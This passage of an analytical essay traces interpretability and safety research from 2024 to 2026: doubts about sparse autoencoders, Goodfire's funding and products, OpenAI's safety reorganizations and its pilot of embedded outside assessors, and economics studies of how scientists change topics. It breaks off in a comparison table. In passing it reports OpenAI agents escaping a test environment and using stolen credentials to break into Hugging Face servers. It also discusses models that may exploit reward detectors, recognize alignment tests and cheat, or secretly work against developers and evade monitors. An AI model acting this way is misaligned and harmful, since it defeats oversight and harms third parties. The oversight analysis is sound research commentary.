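Nobody seems to have counted SAE papers before and after March 2025, so it is hard to say how many researchers outside Google DeepMind stopped working on SAEs. Research on SAEs continued into 2026. Several newer papers test SAEs and their scores instead of trying to improve those scores, as Smith and colleagues had asked. But critics outside Google DeepMind had made similar requests earlier, and disappointing results gave researchers another reason to look for flaws.

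Ambitious work also continued. In January 2026 a forum post presented a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that no one had yet explained. That June, another post looked back on a workshop about using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability. One of Gao's readers was trying to start a research lab that would fully explain one-layer models before moving on to larger ones. However, *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* says that mechanistic interpretability has "somewhat fallen out of fashion."

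Some people changed their work before any announcement. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels studied SAE probes as trainees in the group that Nanda mentors at MATS. So at least some trainees were investigating the same doubts as Google DeepMind while it was still deciding what to do, and they helped produce the evidence for its decision in March. One commenter on the December post had announced almost a year earlier, probably before that decision, that they were moving away from mechanistic interpretability because the ambitious version did not seem to be working.

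Such public statements are rare. Hendrycks began his comment on the December post by thanking Nanda for explaining himself, since "Most people pivot quietly." If he is right, most people who changed direction left no record of when or why.

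## 2024 to 2026: investors and foundations fund interpretability

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said the field was somewhat overinvested in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Within a year, investors put $200 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company whose chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded DeepMind's interpretability team. Goodfire and its backers have explained their reasons, but they all profit if the company looks valuable, so their statements are better evidence of what they thought would persuade people than of what works.

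### From a seed round to takeover talks

McGrath started Goodfire in 2024 with Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who had worked together at RippleMatch, a recruiting startup. Deng (2024) announced the company's first sale of shares to investors on August 15, in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*. A $50 million Series A followed in April 2025, less than a year after the founding, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, so the company was founded after mid-April 2024. Anthropic published its SAE results on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and OpenAI published its results on GPT-4 in June.

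| Date | What happened | Money |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish SAE results on commercial models | |
| August 15, 2024 | Lightspeed Venture Partners leads Goodfire's seed round | $7 million raised |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes negative results on SAEs | |
| April 17, 2025 | Menlo Ventures leads the Series A, and Anthropic joins | $50 million raised |
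| February 5, 2026 | B Capital leads the Series B | $150 million raised, at a valuation of $1.25 billion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's talks about buying Goodfire become public | over $5 billion, explored but not paid |

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* connects the talks to a series of security breaches in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's AI had caused the breaches, inside and outside the company, and staff were struggling to understand how. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during this period. A companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, adds that the two companies also discussed a partnership. Neither company seems to have explained publicly why there was no purchase, but in November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four outside assessors.

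### What the investors said they were buying

The labs' research helped Goodfire raise its first money. Lightspeed's *Goodfire* (2024) cites "recent research results from major AI labs" suggesting that people can map what happens inside a language model. Lightspeed did not name the papers, but the Claude and GPT-4 results were then two or three months old. An engineer can fix a bug in ordinary software by changing one line, Lightspeed wrote, but a developer who wants to change a language model has to retrain it, which can affect everything else it does, or keep trying new prompts. Lightspeed hoped that interpretability would provide a third option, and it expected governments to require companies to explain their AI systems.

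Deng also cited business demand, using a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behavior. The survey shows that businesses want AI to make fewer mistakes, but they might be just as happy with better testing as with interpretability.

Anthropic, a frontier lab, also invested in Goodfire's Series A. In Goodfire's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, but did not mention SAEs. The same month, he published an essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, in which he warned of "a race between interpretability and model intelligence," meaning that models could become extremely capable before anyone understands them. Goodfire's Ho later quoted this warning. The essay probably came too late to attract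 the Series A investors, but anyone considering the Series B could have read it.

According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, Menlo first invested in Goodfire through its Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic. Menlo's and Anthropic's support therefore doesn't represent two fully independent judgments in favor of interpretability. Menlo also describes the Series A as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire did not say how much of the $50 million came from Anthropic.

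Some of the reasons for investing had little to do with interpretability. In *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire*, Chesley (2025) writes that the investment firm Work-Bench had known Ho for over seven years and had backed RippleMatch. Investors in young companies often bet on founders, expecting the product to change. If these investors did the same, a bad result about one method would matter little to them as long as they trusted the founders to find another.

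The stated reasons for the Series B were broader again. Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* lists research, the next version of the product, and partnerships involving AI agents and the life sciences as uses for the money. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026) lists DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt as new investors, while most of the other named investors already owned shares. B Capital, which led the round, had also taken part in the Series A. Existing investors know a company better than new ones do, but a higher valuation also makes their earlier shares look more valuable.

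### What Goodfire sells

The product Goodfire described in 2024 was close to what people then hoped SAEs would make possible. Engineers would find, label and inspect concepts inside a model, then turn them up or down to change its behavior. Deng called this "brain surgery" and expected it to reduce the need for trial-and-error prompting.

In early 2025, Wu and colleagues at Stanford tested a similar claim and found that plain prompts steered models far better than SAEs did. They did not test Goodfire's software, which might have done better, but their result gave customers good reason to ask for a comparison with prompting before paying for such a tool.

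Three months later, in its Series A announcement, Goodfire still listed SAEs among the advances its researchers had pioneered. Its platform, Ember, was supposed to give users "direct, programmable access" to a model's internal thoughts. In an essay later that year, Ho described SAEs as one of several current methods and as evidence that models contain concepts people can recognize.

By February 2026, Goodfire's emphasis had changed. Its announcement *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a "model design environment" for studying training data, correcting a model's behavior and monitoring it in use, and does not mention sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Goodfire was working with a limited number of customers and looking for a few partners who wanted custom models.

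Goodfire's main example for language models is a training run that, by the company's own figure, halved the rate of made-up information. "Features as Rewards," a research post from that month, indicates the approach, which is to use what researchers can detect inside a model as a reward during reinforcement learning. As with RLHF, the model may learn to exploit whatever produces the reward. It might stop inventing facts or invent them in a way the detector misses, and only a separate check of its answers can show which happened.

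Goodfire also works on parameter decomposition, an alternative to SAEs. An SAE breaks down a model's activations, which change with every input. Parameter decomposition breaks down the weights, which stay the same once training ends:

weights = part 1 + part 2 + part 3 + …

The aim is to find parts that each do a recognizable job, so that only a few of them matter for any one input. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes Goodfire's version, SPD, which removes parts one by one and checks whether the output changes. Suppose researchers have split a model into 1,000 parts and want to know how it closes a quotation mark. If they remove 990 parts together and the model still closes it correctly, the other ten are enough to do the job. Removing one part at a time can mislead them, though, because if two parts do the same job,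 removing either one alone won't change the output and both will look useless.

Goodfire's other line of business is science. Prima Mente, a healthcare startup, had built a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA. According to SiliconANGLE, Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which the existing literature had not linked to diagnosis. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The finding needs testing on new patients, because a model can pick up a pattern that holds only for the patients in its training data.

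The March 2025 results matter much less for this kind of work, because Smith and colleagues had tested whether SAEs could detect something they could already name and label. To train a linear probe for fragment length, researchers at Prima Mente would first have had to suspect that length mattered. McGrath had made a similar point in his reply to Google DeepMind. He had also co-written a paper on extracting new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and teaching them to a grandmaster.

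Goodfire names the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization, as partners. Patrick Hsu, a cofounder of Arc, credited Goodfire's tools with finding new biological concepts in Evo 2, Arc's DNA model. The partnerships and Hsu's comments are some evidence of demand, but Goodfire's funding announcements don't include revenue figures, and a partner who gets free help from skilled researchers may be enthusiastic without being willing to pay.

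### A bet that SAEs were unnecessary

The Information reported that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work during the talks with OpenAI. Cammarata had helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, advised Goodfire when it started and later joined the company. In October 2026 he published a 26,000-word essay arguing that researchers may never have needed SAEs.

The case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) began with neurons like the one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames most of the apparent mess in the network's later layers on ordinary design flaws and weak tools for studying neurons.

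He trained an improved version of InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, adding changes that other engineers had invented to help deep networks learn. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of those in the improved version's.

Cammarata also varied the size of the network by a factor of 300 and found that neurons in smaller networks were less specific. One neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had several neurons for particular cars. If superposition were the cause, a smaller network should instead have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

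His evidence for language models is more preliminary. He examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, counting each neuron's positive and negative values as separate cases. About 90% of these cases had one main role, another 7% had two related roles, and he could not yet explain 2 to 4%. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not guess its purpose. The two studies used different models and standards, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to better tools.

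Much depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to "iy," then to "diy," and finally to "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." The progression makes sense once someone points it out, but a rater who expects a connection might find one between concepts that have little to do with each other. Weak activations also complicate the judgment, as they did for Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on where he sets the thresholds, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

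Some researchers were delighted with the paper, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts, who had defended interpretability against skeptics in 2025, considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was also doubtful, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

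Whether or not Cammarata is right, the essay makes it hard to interpret the talks as support for SAEs. A frontier lab was considering paying billions of dollars for a company, and the work that most interested its chief executive rejected the reason for building SAEs.

### Grants and public money

Foundations and governments also funded interpretability, mostly through programs with a wider purpose. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) included interpretability topics in its 2025 request for proposals on technical AI safety. Irving first announced £15 million for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which awarded £27 million in its first round. The two figures overlap, and both cover many kinds of alignment research besides interpretability.

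The US government has funded the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing resource that lets outside researchers run experiments on the internals of large open models without owning the computers. The project is led by Bau, who defended curiosity-driven research after Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn. Shared equipment like this is well suited to such research because researchers can use it without promising a customer or a better benchmark score.

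Some donors are also investors. Eric Schmidt helped pay for OpenAI's 2023 grants to outside researchers, which listed interpretability as a topic, and in 2026 he bought shares in Goodfire. His philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, also funds AI safety research. A researcher who applied to all of these sources might have depended on fewer people than it seemed.

### Why the money kept growing

The investors in the Series A may not have known about Google DeepMind's results. Goodfire announced the round only weeks after Smith and colleagues published them, and a $50 million investment usually takes longer than that to negotiate. But Goodfire itself knew, since McGrath replied publicly to the decision, and Anthropic had its own interpretability researchers who could judge the evidence. Goodfire announced the Series B ten months after the Series A, so investors in the later round are unlikely to have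 missed the results.

The later investors were more likely betting on something broader than SAEs. Goodfire's 2026 pitch, which emphasized training, monitoring and biology, supports this. However, a company that had lost faith in SAEs would have had good reason to change its pitch in the same way. The investors' public statements are consistent with their having backed interpretability in general all along, but also with their having accepted a new pitch when the old one became harder to make.

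Demand from frontier labs may explain part of the Series A, since Anthropic invested and Goodfire promised joint projects with frontier model developers. The strongest evidence of such demand is OpenAI's interest after the breaches, but this came months after the Series B, so it can help explain a price of over $5 billion, though not the earlier $1.25 billion valuation.

Investors also don't need interpretability to be likely to succeed. Suppose someone thinks Goodfire has a 10% chance of becoming worth $20 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The expected value is

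0.1 × $20 billion + 0.9 × $0 = $2 billion

A valuation of $1.25 billion can look cheap even to an investor who expects a 90% chance of losing everything, if we ignore the years of waiting and any later sale of new shares. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release can't accept a 90% chance that the tool used to check it will fail. An investor can also profit even if the method never works reliably. At the price OpenAI reportedly explored, the Series B shares would have roughly quadrupled in value in less than a year.

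The money mattered to researchers whatever the reasons for it. In 2025 Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide researched interpretability full-time. The Series B alone comes to about $1 million per researcher. Goodfire's staff describe having left startups and nonprofits they had founded and "put academic career paths on hold" to join, and in October 2025 the company announced a fellowship for interpretability research. Someone who had given up on getting a job working on SAEs at Google DeepMind in March 2025 could therefore find more money for interpretability a year later, though much of it was for methods other than SAEs.

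## 2026: OpenAI reorganizes its safety teams and admits outside assessors

OpenAI also reorganized its own safety staff in the year it talked to Goodfire. Between February and August 2026, it broke up one team, put its safety teams under its research leadership and, according to a report it disputes, disbanded another. In November it agreed to let four outside organizations examine some of its work from inside the company.

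### Three reorganizations

The first change had little to do with research. In February, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the Mission Alignment team's seven members to other teams. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reported that Achiam, the team's leader, became "chief futurist" and described his new role in almost the same words as that mission. He resigned in July.

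The Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved in 2024, ran experiments on supervising superhuman models. The Mission Alignment team had a much broader purpose, though Gizmodo guessed that it was Superalignment's successor. OpenAI does not seem to have ended a research agenda when it closed the Mission Alignment team, and nobody seems to have cited a technical finding as the reason.

The July change affected a much larger amount of technical work. Johannes Heidecke had been head of safety systems since 2024, and his work covered alignment, rule-based rewards for training and tests for dangerous capabilities. On July 10, Wired reported that he was leaving. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. The work continued under new managers. Stan notes that OpenAI had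 already put its safety organization under a research leader once in the previous two years.

OpenAI gave an organizational reason. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before," according to Gizmodo. He did not say that any line of safety research had failed.

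That same month OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the escape, and divided the team's work on assessing and containing catastrophic risks among senior staff in existing teams. The company called this streamlining ahead of its public share sale. OpenAI denied the report and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

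Before OpenAI replied, Constantin had argued that no single team now had a full view of the risks. By OpenAI's account, Jain has that view, but a manager who oversees several groups is no substitute for a team whose job is to compare risks. An agent that can break into servers and also speed up AI development may be more dangerous than a specialist in either area would conclude, and someone has to be looking for such combinations. Neither side mentioned a technical finding that would explain the change.

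OpenAI was also replacing executives who had nothing to do with safety, so these changes were not necessarily a retreat from safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among those who left that summer, along with the head of ethics and a former leader of safety teams. One source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. However, Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization when those models were found to be hacking other companies.

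In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, and said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

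### Influence and independence

OpenAI argues that the July merger lets safety staff do more by placing them inside model development. Chen told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This is plausible, because a safety researcher who works with the people training a model can point out that a planned reward will teach it to hide its mistakes while the reward is still easy to change, whereas one who first sees the model shortly before its release can ask for a delay, a filter or more tests.

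Critics worry about who can overrule the safety teams. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out that the teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Safety staff who want to hold back a model therefore have to persuade the executives responsible for building it. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues more broadly that the October firings are evidence that companies can't be trusted to police themselves.

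A separate team isn't necessarily powerful, though. The Superalignment team had its own leaders and a public promise of computing power, but managers still turned down its requests. Gizmodo also found no direct evidence that OpenAI had reorganized to release products faster. The best evidence would be a list of launches that safety staff had delayed or changed before and after July, but outsiders don't have one and would need access to OpenAI to get it.

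### From a pledge to a pilot

OpenAI had used outside testers for years. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies shared their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

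In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement. METR could send the model questions remotely and read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. With this kind of arrangement, outsiders can examine how a model behaves but must rely on the company's account for most of what happened in training.

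After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on September 12 Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes them. OpenAI wanted assessors to check the arguments in its safety cases by asking whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed their conditions, and whether training rewards deception. Assessors would also try to get past the company's safeguards.

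The principles give a lab time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, which attackers could copy. It is harder to justify when assessors find that the company's safety case was wrong, because the public would want to know even if the company had since corrected it.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The table is based on Transluce's account of its terms and on the descriptions quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI.

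| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, saved copies from during training, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to debug it | Model internals, which it will study with its own software |
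| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed | Saved copies of the model, records of training and testing, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |

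Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI defined METR's first phase by a single training run, and METR can choose what to investigate within that run. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, in which METR would test OpenAI's monitoring.

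Unlike the other three assessors, Goodfire is producing findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire, so readers have more reason to ask about its independence than about the others'.

### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

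Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

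Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it finds that a released model behaves well on OpenAI's alignment tests, while an unreleased one recognizes the tests and cheats. The public report could include only the first result. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that Transluce can't settle with OpenAI's staff and executives. So someone outside the research organization would learn about the cheating, but other alignment researchers would not.

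Apollo will publish two reports, one on what gets rewarded in training and one on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

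Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. If the monitoring records show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can only say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Both organizations negotiated the right to describe such limits. Transluce says it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell when an assessment was incomplete, though not what a wider one would have found.

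### The earlier promise

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors and useful questions without being forced to. But he argued that the pilot does not meet Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI did not mention that pledge and presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible. To him this looked like a retreat from a much stronger commitment, though he hoped the pilot would be a step toward it.

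Transluce agrees about the facts, saying its access goes beyond what outside evaluators have generally had but is "not comparable" to an employee's. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack, wrote on X that the September promise was "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with that employee. Von Arx argued that outside researchers learn from employees what they are missing. This is probably the most important practical objection, because an assessor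 can't request a document without some idea that it exists.

OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. An employee with a complaint may still be reluctant to talk if the company knows about the conversation, especially after the October firings.

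### What the pilot opens to outsiders

Before the pilot, researchers studying whether reinforcement learning teaches frontier models to deceive could experiment on open models or test finished commercial ones. Now METR can look for misbehavior in a frontier lab's largest training run and compare saved copies of the model to see when the misbehavior began. Apollo can check the training data and rewards for a cause. Apollo already had a scientific reason to look at training, because its earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues.

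The outside assessments directly benefit far fewer people than OpenAI's 2023 grants or Google DeepMind's free SAEs. OpenAI chose the four organizations and agreed on the questions with them. Other researchers will mostly have to work from the published reports, and they can't rerun the analyses because they aren't allowed to see the data.

The pilot also takes up the assessors' time. Apollo's share alone is 24 months of one person's work, which its staff could have spent on questions OpenAI had no part in choosing. Transluce says it will continue its fully public research alongside the pilot.

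Transluce's six weeks end in about mid-January 2027. It then intends to carry out a broader assessment early that year, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. Transluce's list of granted and refused requests should give outsiders their first detailed evidence of how much the restrictions matter in practice.

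## How to tell a response to evidence from a response to opportunity

In many of the cases so far, outsiders changed direction without explaining why. We can't infer the reason by counting papers, because researchers stop publishing on a method whether they have stopped believing in it or lost their grant for it. Five questions help, because their answers should differ depending on whether evidence or opportunity drove the change.

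| Question | If evidence moved people | If opportunity moved people |
|---|---|---|
| When did they move? | After results came out, even if jobs and tools stayed the same | After jobs, money or tools changed, even without new results |
| Did people who need little from the labs move too? | Yes, about as much as everyone else | Much less than people who relied on the labs |
| Did they leave only the failed method? | Usually, and they kept working on the same topic | Not necessarily, because lost money can end work that was going well |
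| Do their papers engage with the results? | Yes, often by repeating or disputing the experiments | Rarely, or only in passing |
| Did they return when resources came back? | Only if new results gave them a reason | Yes |

The same questions work in reverse when people join an agenda, but no single answer is decisive. People close to a lab may hear about a result months before it is published, and so seem to move too early to be responding to it. A bad result about one method can be a good reason to leave the whole topic, as Marks argued when linear probes beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs). People who quit a topic seldom write a paper about quitting. Economists have studied other sciences where it is clearer what changed and when, and their results give some idea of how far to trust each question.

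### What it costs to redirect a scientist

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how much money it takes to change what biomedical scientists work on. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets money aside for a topic it chooses and invites applications. Myers compared the text of the invitations with scientists' earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare terms, and looked at who applied.

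Similarity to past work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to make up for a topic being one standard deviation further from a scientist's past work. An early abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra funding at $1 million a year.

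A move of one standard deviation is fairly small. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that scientist, a move of that size is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

If biomedical scientists abandoned a subject in large numbers after a small funding cut, the cut alone would be unlikely to explain it. AI researchers can probably change topics more easily. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000, whereas someone who switches from SAEs to linear probes can keep the same computers, the same models and most of her skills. This makes it harder to infer why AI researchers left a topic from what they left. A researcher who drops SAEs but stays in interpretability may have judged that only SAEs had failed, or she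 may have made the easiest switch available.

Dinerstein (2019) summarizes an early version of Myers's work in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* and reports that many scientists returned to their main interests once the award ended, as one would expect if they had changed topics for the money.

Some apparent moves are mostly changes of wording. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European and US health programs and finds that strategic funding changed project descriptions more than the resulting papers. Counting grant titles would therefore exaggerate how much the research changed. The same could easily happen in alignment, where one experiment can often count as interpretability, oversight or monitoring.

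### What a cheap tool can do

The Kinect, a motion sensor for Microsoft's Xbox, went on sale on November 4, 2010. A week later, a Spanish student released free software that let other devices use it. The sensor cost $150, while earlier 3D cameras cost $10,000 to $20,000. It also did much of the work that researchers had previously written their own programs to do. Microsoft had designed it for games and at first opposed the hackers, so the company had not timed the release to a promising moment in the research.

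Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used this accident to study how a tool changes research. They followed 12,549 researchers who had published on motion sensing before the launch and 9,590 who first did so afterward, and compared each group with researchers who had similar records from 2007 to 2010.

| Average papers per year | Before Kinect | After Kinect |
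|---|---|---|
| Already working on motion sensing | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Similar researchers | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Newcomers to motion sensing | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Similar researchers | 1.09 | 1.02 |

After further statistical adjustments, the established group produced 9% more papers than similar researchers, and the newcomers produced 65% more. The newcomers also spread their work over more topics. The gaps opened only after the launch, so an earlier trend is unlikely to explain them.

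The 65% is probably too high for a typical outsider. Furman and Teodoridis counted people as newcomers only if they went on to publish about motion sensing, which leaves out anyone who bought a Kinect but never published on it. The 9% does not have this problem, because those researchers had qualified before the launch.

Still, the study shows that researchers can rush into a topic after a cheap tool becomes available, without any new result about which ideas are sound. This makes it a useful comparison for Gemma Scope, which also replaced expensive preparation with a free download.

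### What a bad result can do

In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) studied what happens to a research area when a journal retracts a paper. They began with 1,104 retracted biomedical papers and found earlier papers by other people on the same subjects. They compared these earlier papers with the ones printed next to them in the same journal issues.

After a retraction, citations to the related papers fell by about 6% relative to the comparison papers, while the retracted papers themselves lost 69%. Where the retraction left the findings intact, for example because a publisher had printed an article twice, citations to the related papers didn't fall. The reason for the retraction therefore mattered, as it should if scientists were responding to evidence. Related papers that the retracted work had cited gained about 6%, so some scientists also seem to have stayed in the area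 and returned to more reliable work.

Other results suggest that scientists were protecting their reputations too. Azoulay and colleagues looked separately at retractions where the findings were definitely unreliable, and found that citations to related papers fell by 7.8% after fraud but did not fall on average after honest mistakes. University scientists cited the related papers about 5% less, while citations from company scientists hardly changed. The researchers expected companies to keep pursuing an idea that might lead to a product, whatever other scientists thought of the field.

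This is the best-measured example of checking whether less dependent people also moved, and even here the result is ambiguous. Fraud may be a sign of more undiscovered fraud in related work, which would be a sound reason to stay away from it. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that concern for status played an important role, but they could not measure it separately from learning.

In areas with a definitely unreliable paper, the number of new papers fell by about 27%, and NIH funding also fell, by about 74%. Neither showed any sign of recovery. But the researchers counted a grant only if it led to a paper in the area within three years. If a scientist kept her grant and wrote about something else, the area's measured funding would fall even if the NIH had cut nothing.

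### An invented comparison

The numbers below are invented because a real count of SAE papers around March 2025 isn't available. Suppose a lab stops working on SAEs. A difference-in-differences calculation compares the change in the number of SAE papers by outsiders with the change in the number of papers on a similar topic that the lab's decision did not affect. This example uses data attribution, which traces a model's answers back to its training examples, as the similar topic.

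| Papers by outsiders per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Data attribution | 40 | 60 | +20 |

effect = (44 − 40) − (60 − 40) = −16

The comparison suggests that outsiders published 16 fewer SAE papers a month than they would have if the lab had not withdrawn. The number of SAE papers still grew slightly, so counting them alone would hide this effect. The estimate assumes that both topics would have grown equally without the withdrawal, which could be wrong for several reasons.

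- **A boom.** The calculation removes a boom that lifts both topics equally. But if a new product made data attribution fashionable and accounts for 16 of its 20 extra papers, general growth added only 4, and the withdrawal had no effect at all. Checking whether the topics grew at the same rate beforehand helps, but it can't rule out a boom that starts in the same month.
- **Switching.** Suppose both topics would have reached 52 papers, but 8 papers' worth of SAE researchers moved to data attribution. SAEs then end at 44 and data attribution at 60. The calculation still gives −16, although the true loss is 8, because it counts each switch twice.
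- **Publication delay.** The average of 44 might consist of 58 papers a month in the first half of the year and 30 in the second, as people finished old projects and did not start new ones. With data attribution steady at 60, the estimate after six months would be only −2, and for the second half it would be −30.
- **A tool release.** If the lab gave away a set of trained SAEs on its way out, and students used them for 10 extra papers a month, the withdrawal itself cost 26 papers. The release hid part of the loss.

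Even a perfect estimate of the shift's size wouldn't explain why it happened. One way to investigate is to split the papers into two groups, according to whether their authors depended on the lab. Suppose each group wrote 20 SAE papers a month before the lab's decision and would have written 30 a month afterward without it. The dependent group now writes 18, a shortfall of 40%, and the independent group writes 26, a shortfall of 13%. Both groups could read the same results, so lost resources probably explain much of the gap. But people who work with the lab may also understand its experiments better or trust its judgment more, and either would make them leave faster even if their prospects hadn't changed.

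### The cases compared

"Too thin" marks questions that the public record can't answer.

| Case | Timing | People least dependent on labs | What people left or joined | Engagement with results | Return | Most likely reading |
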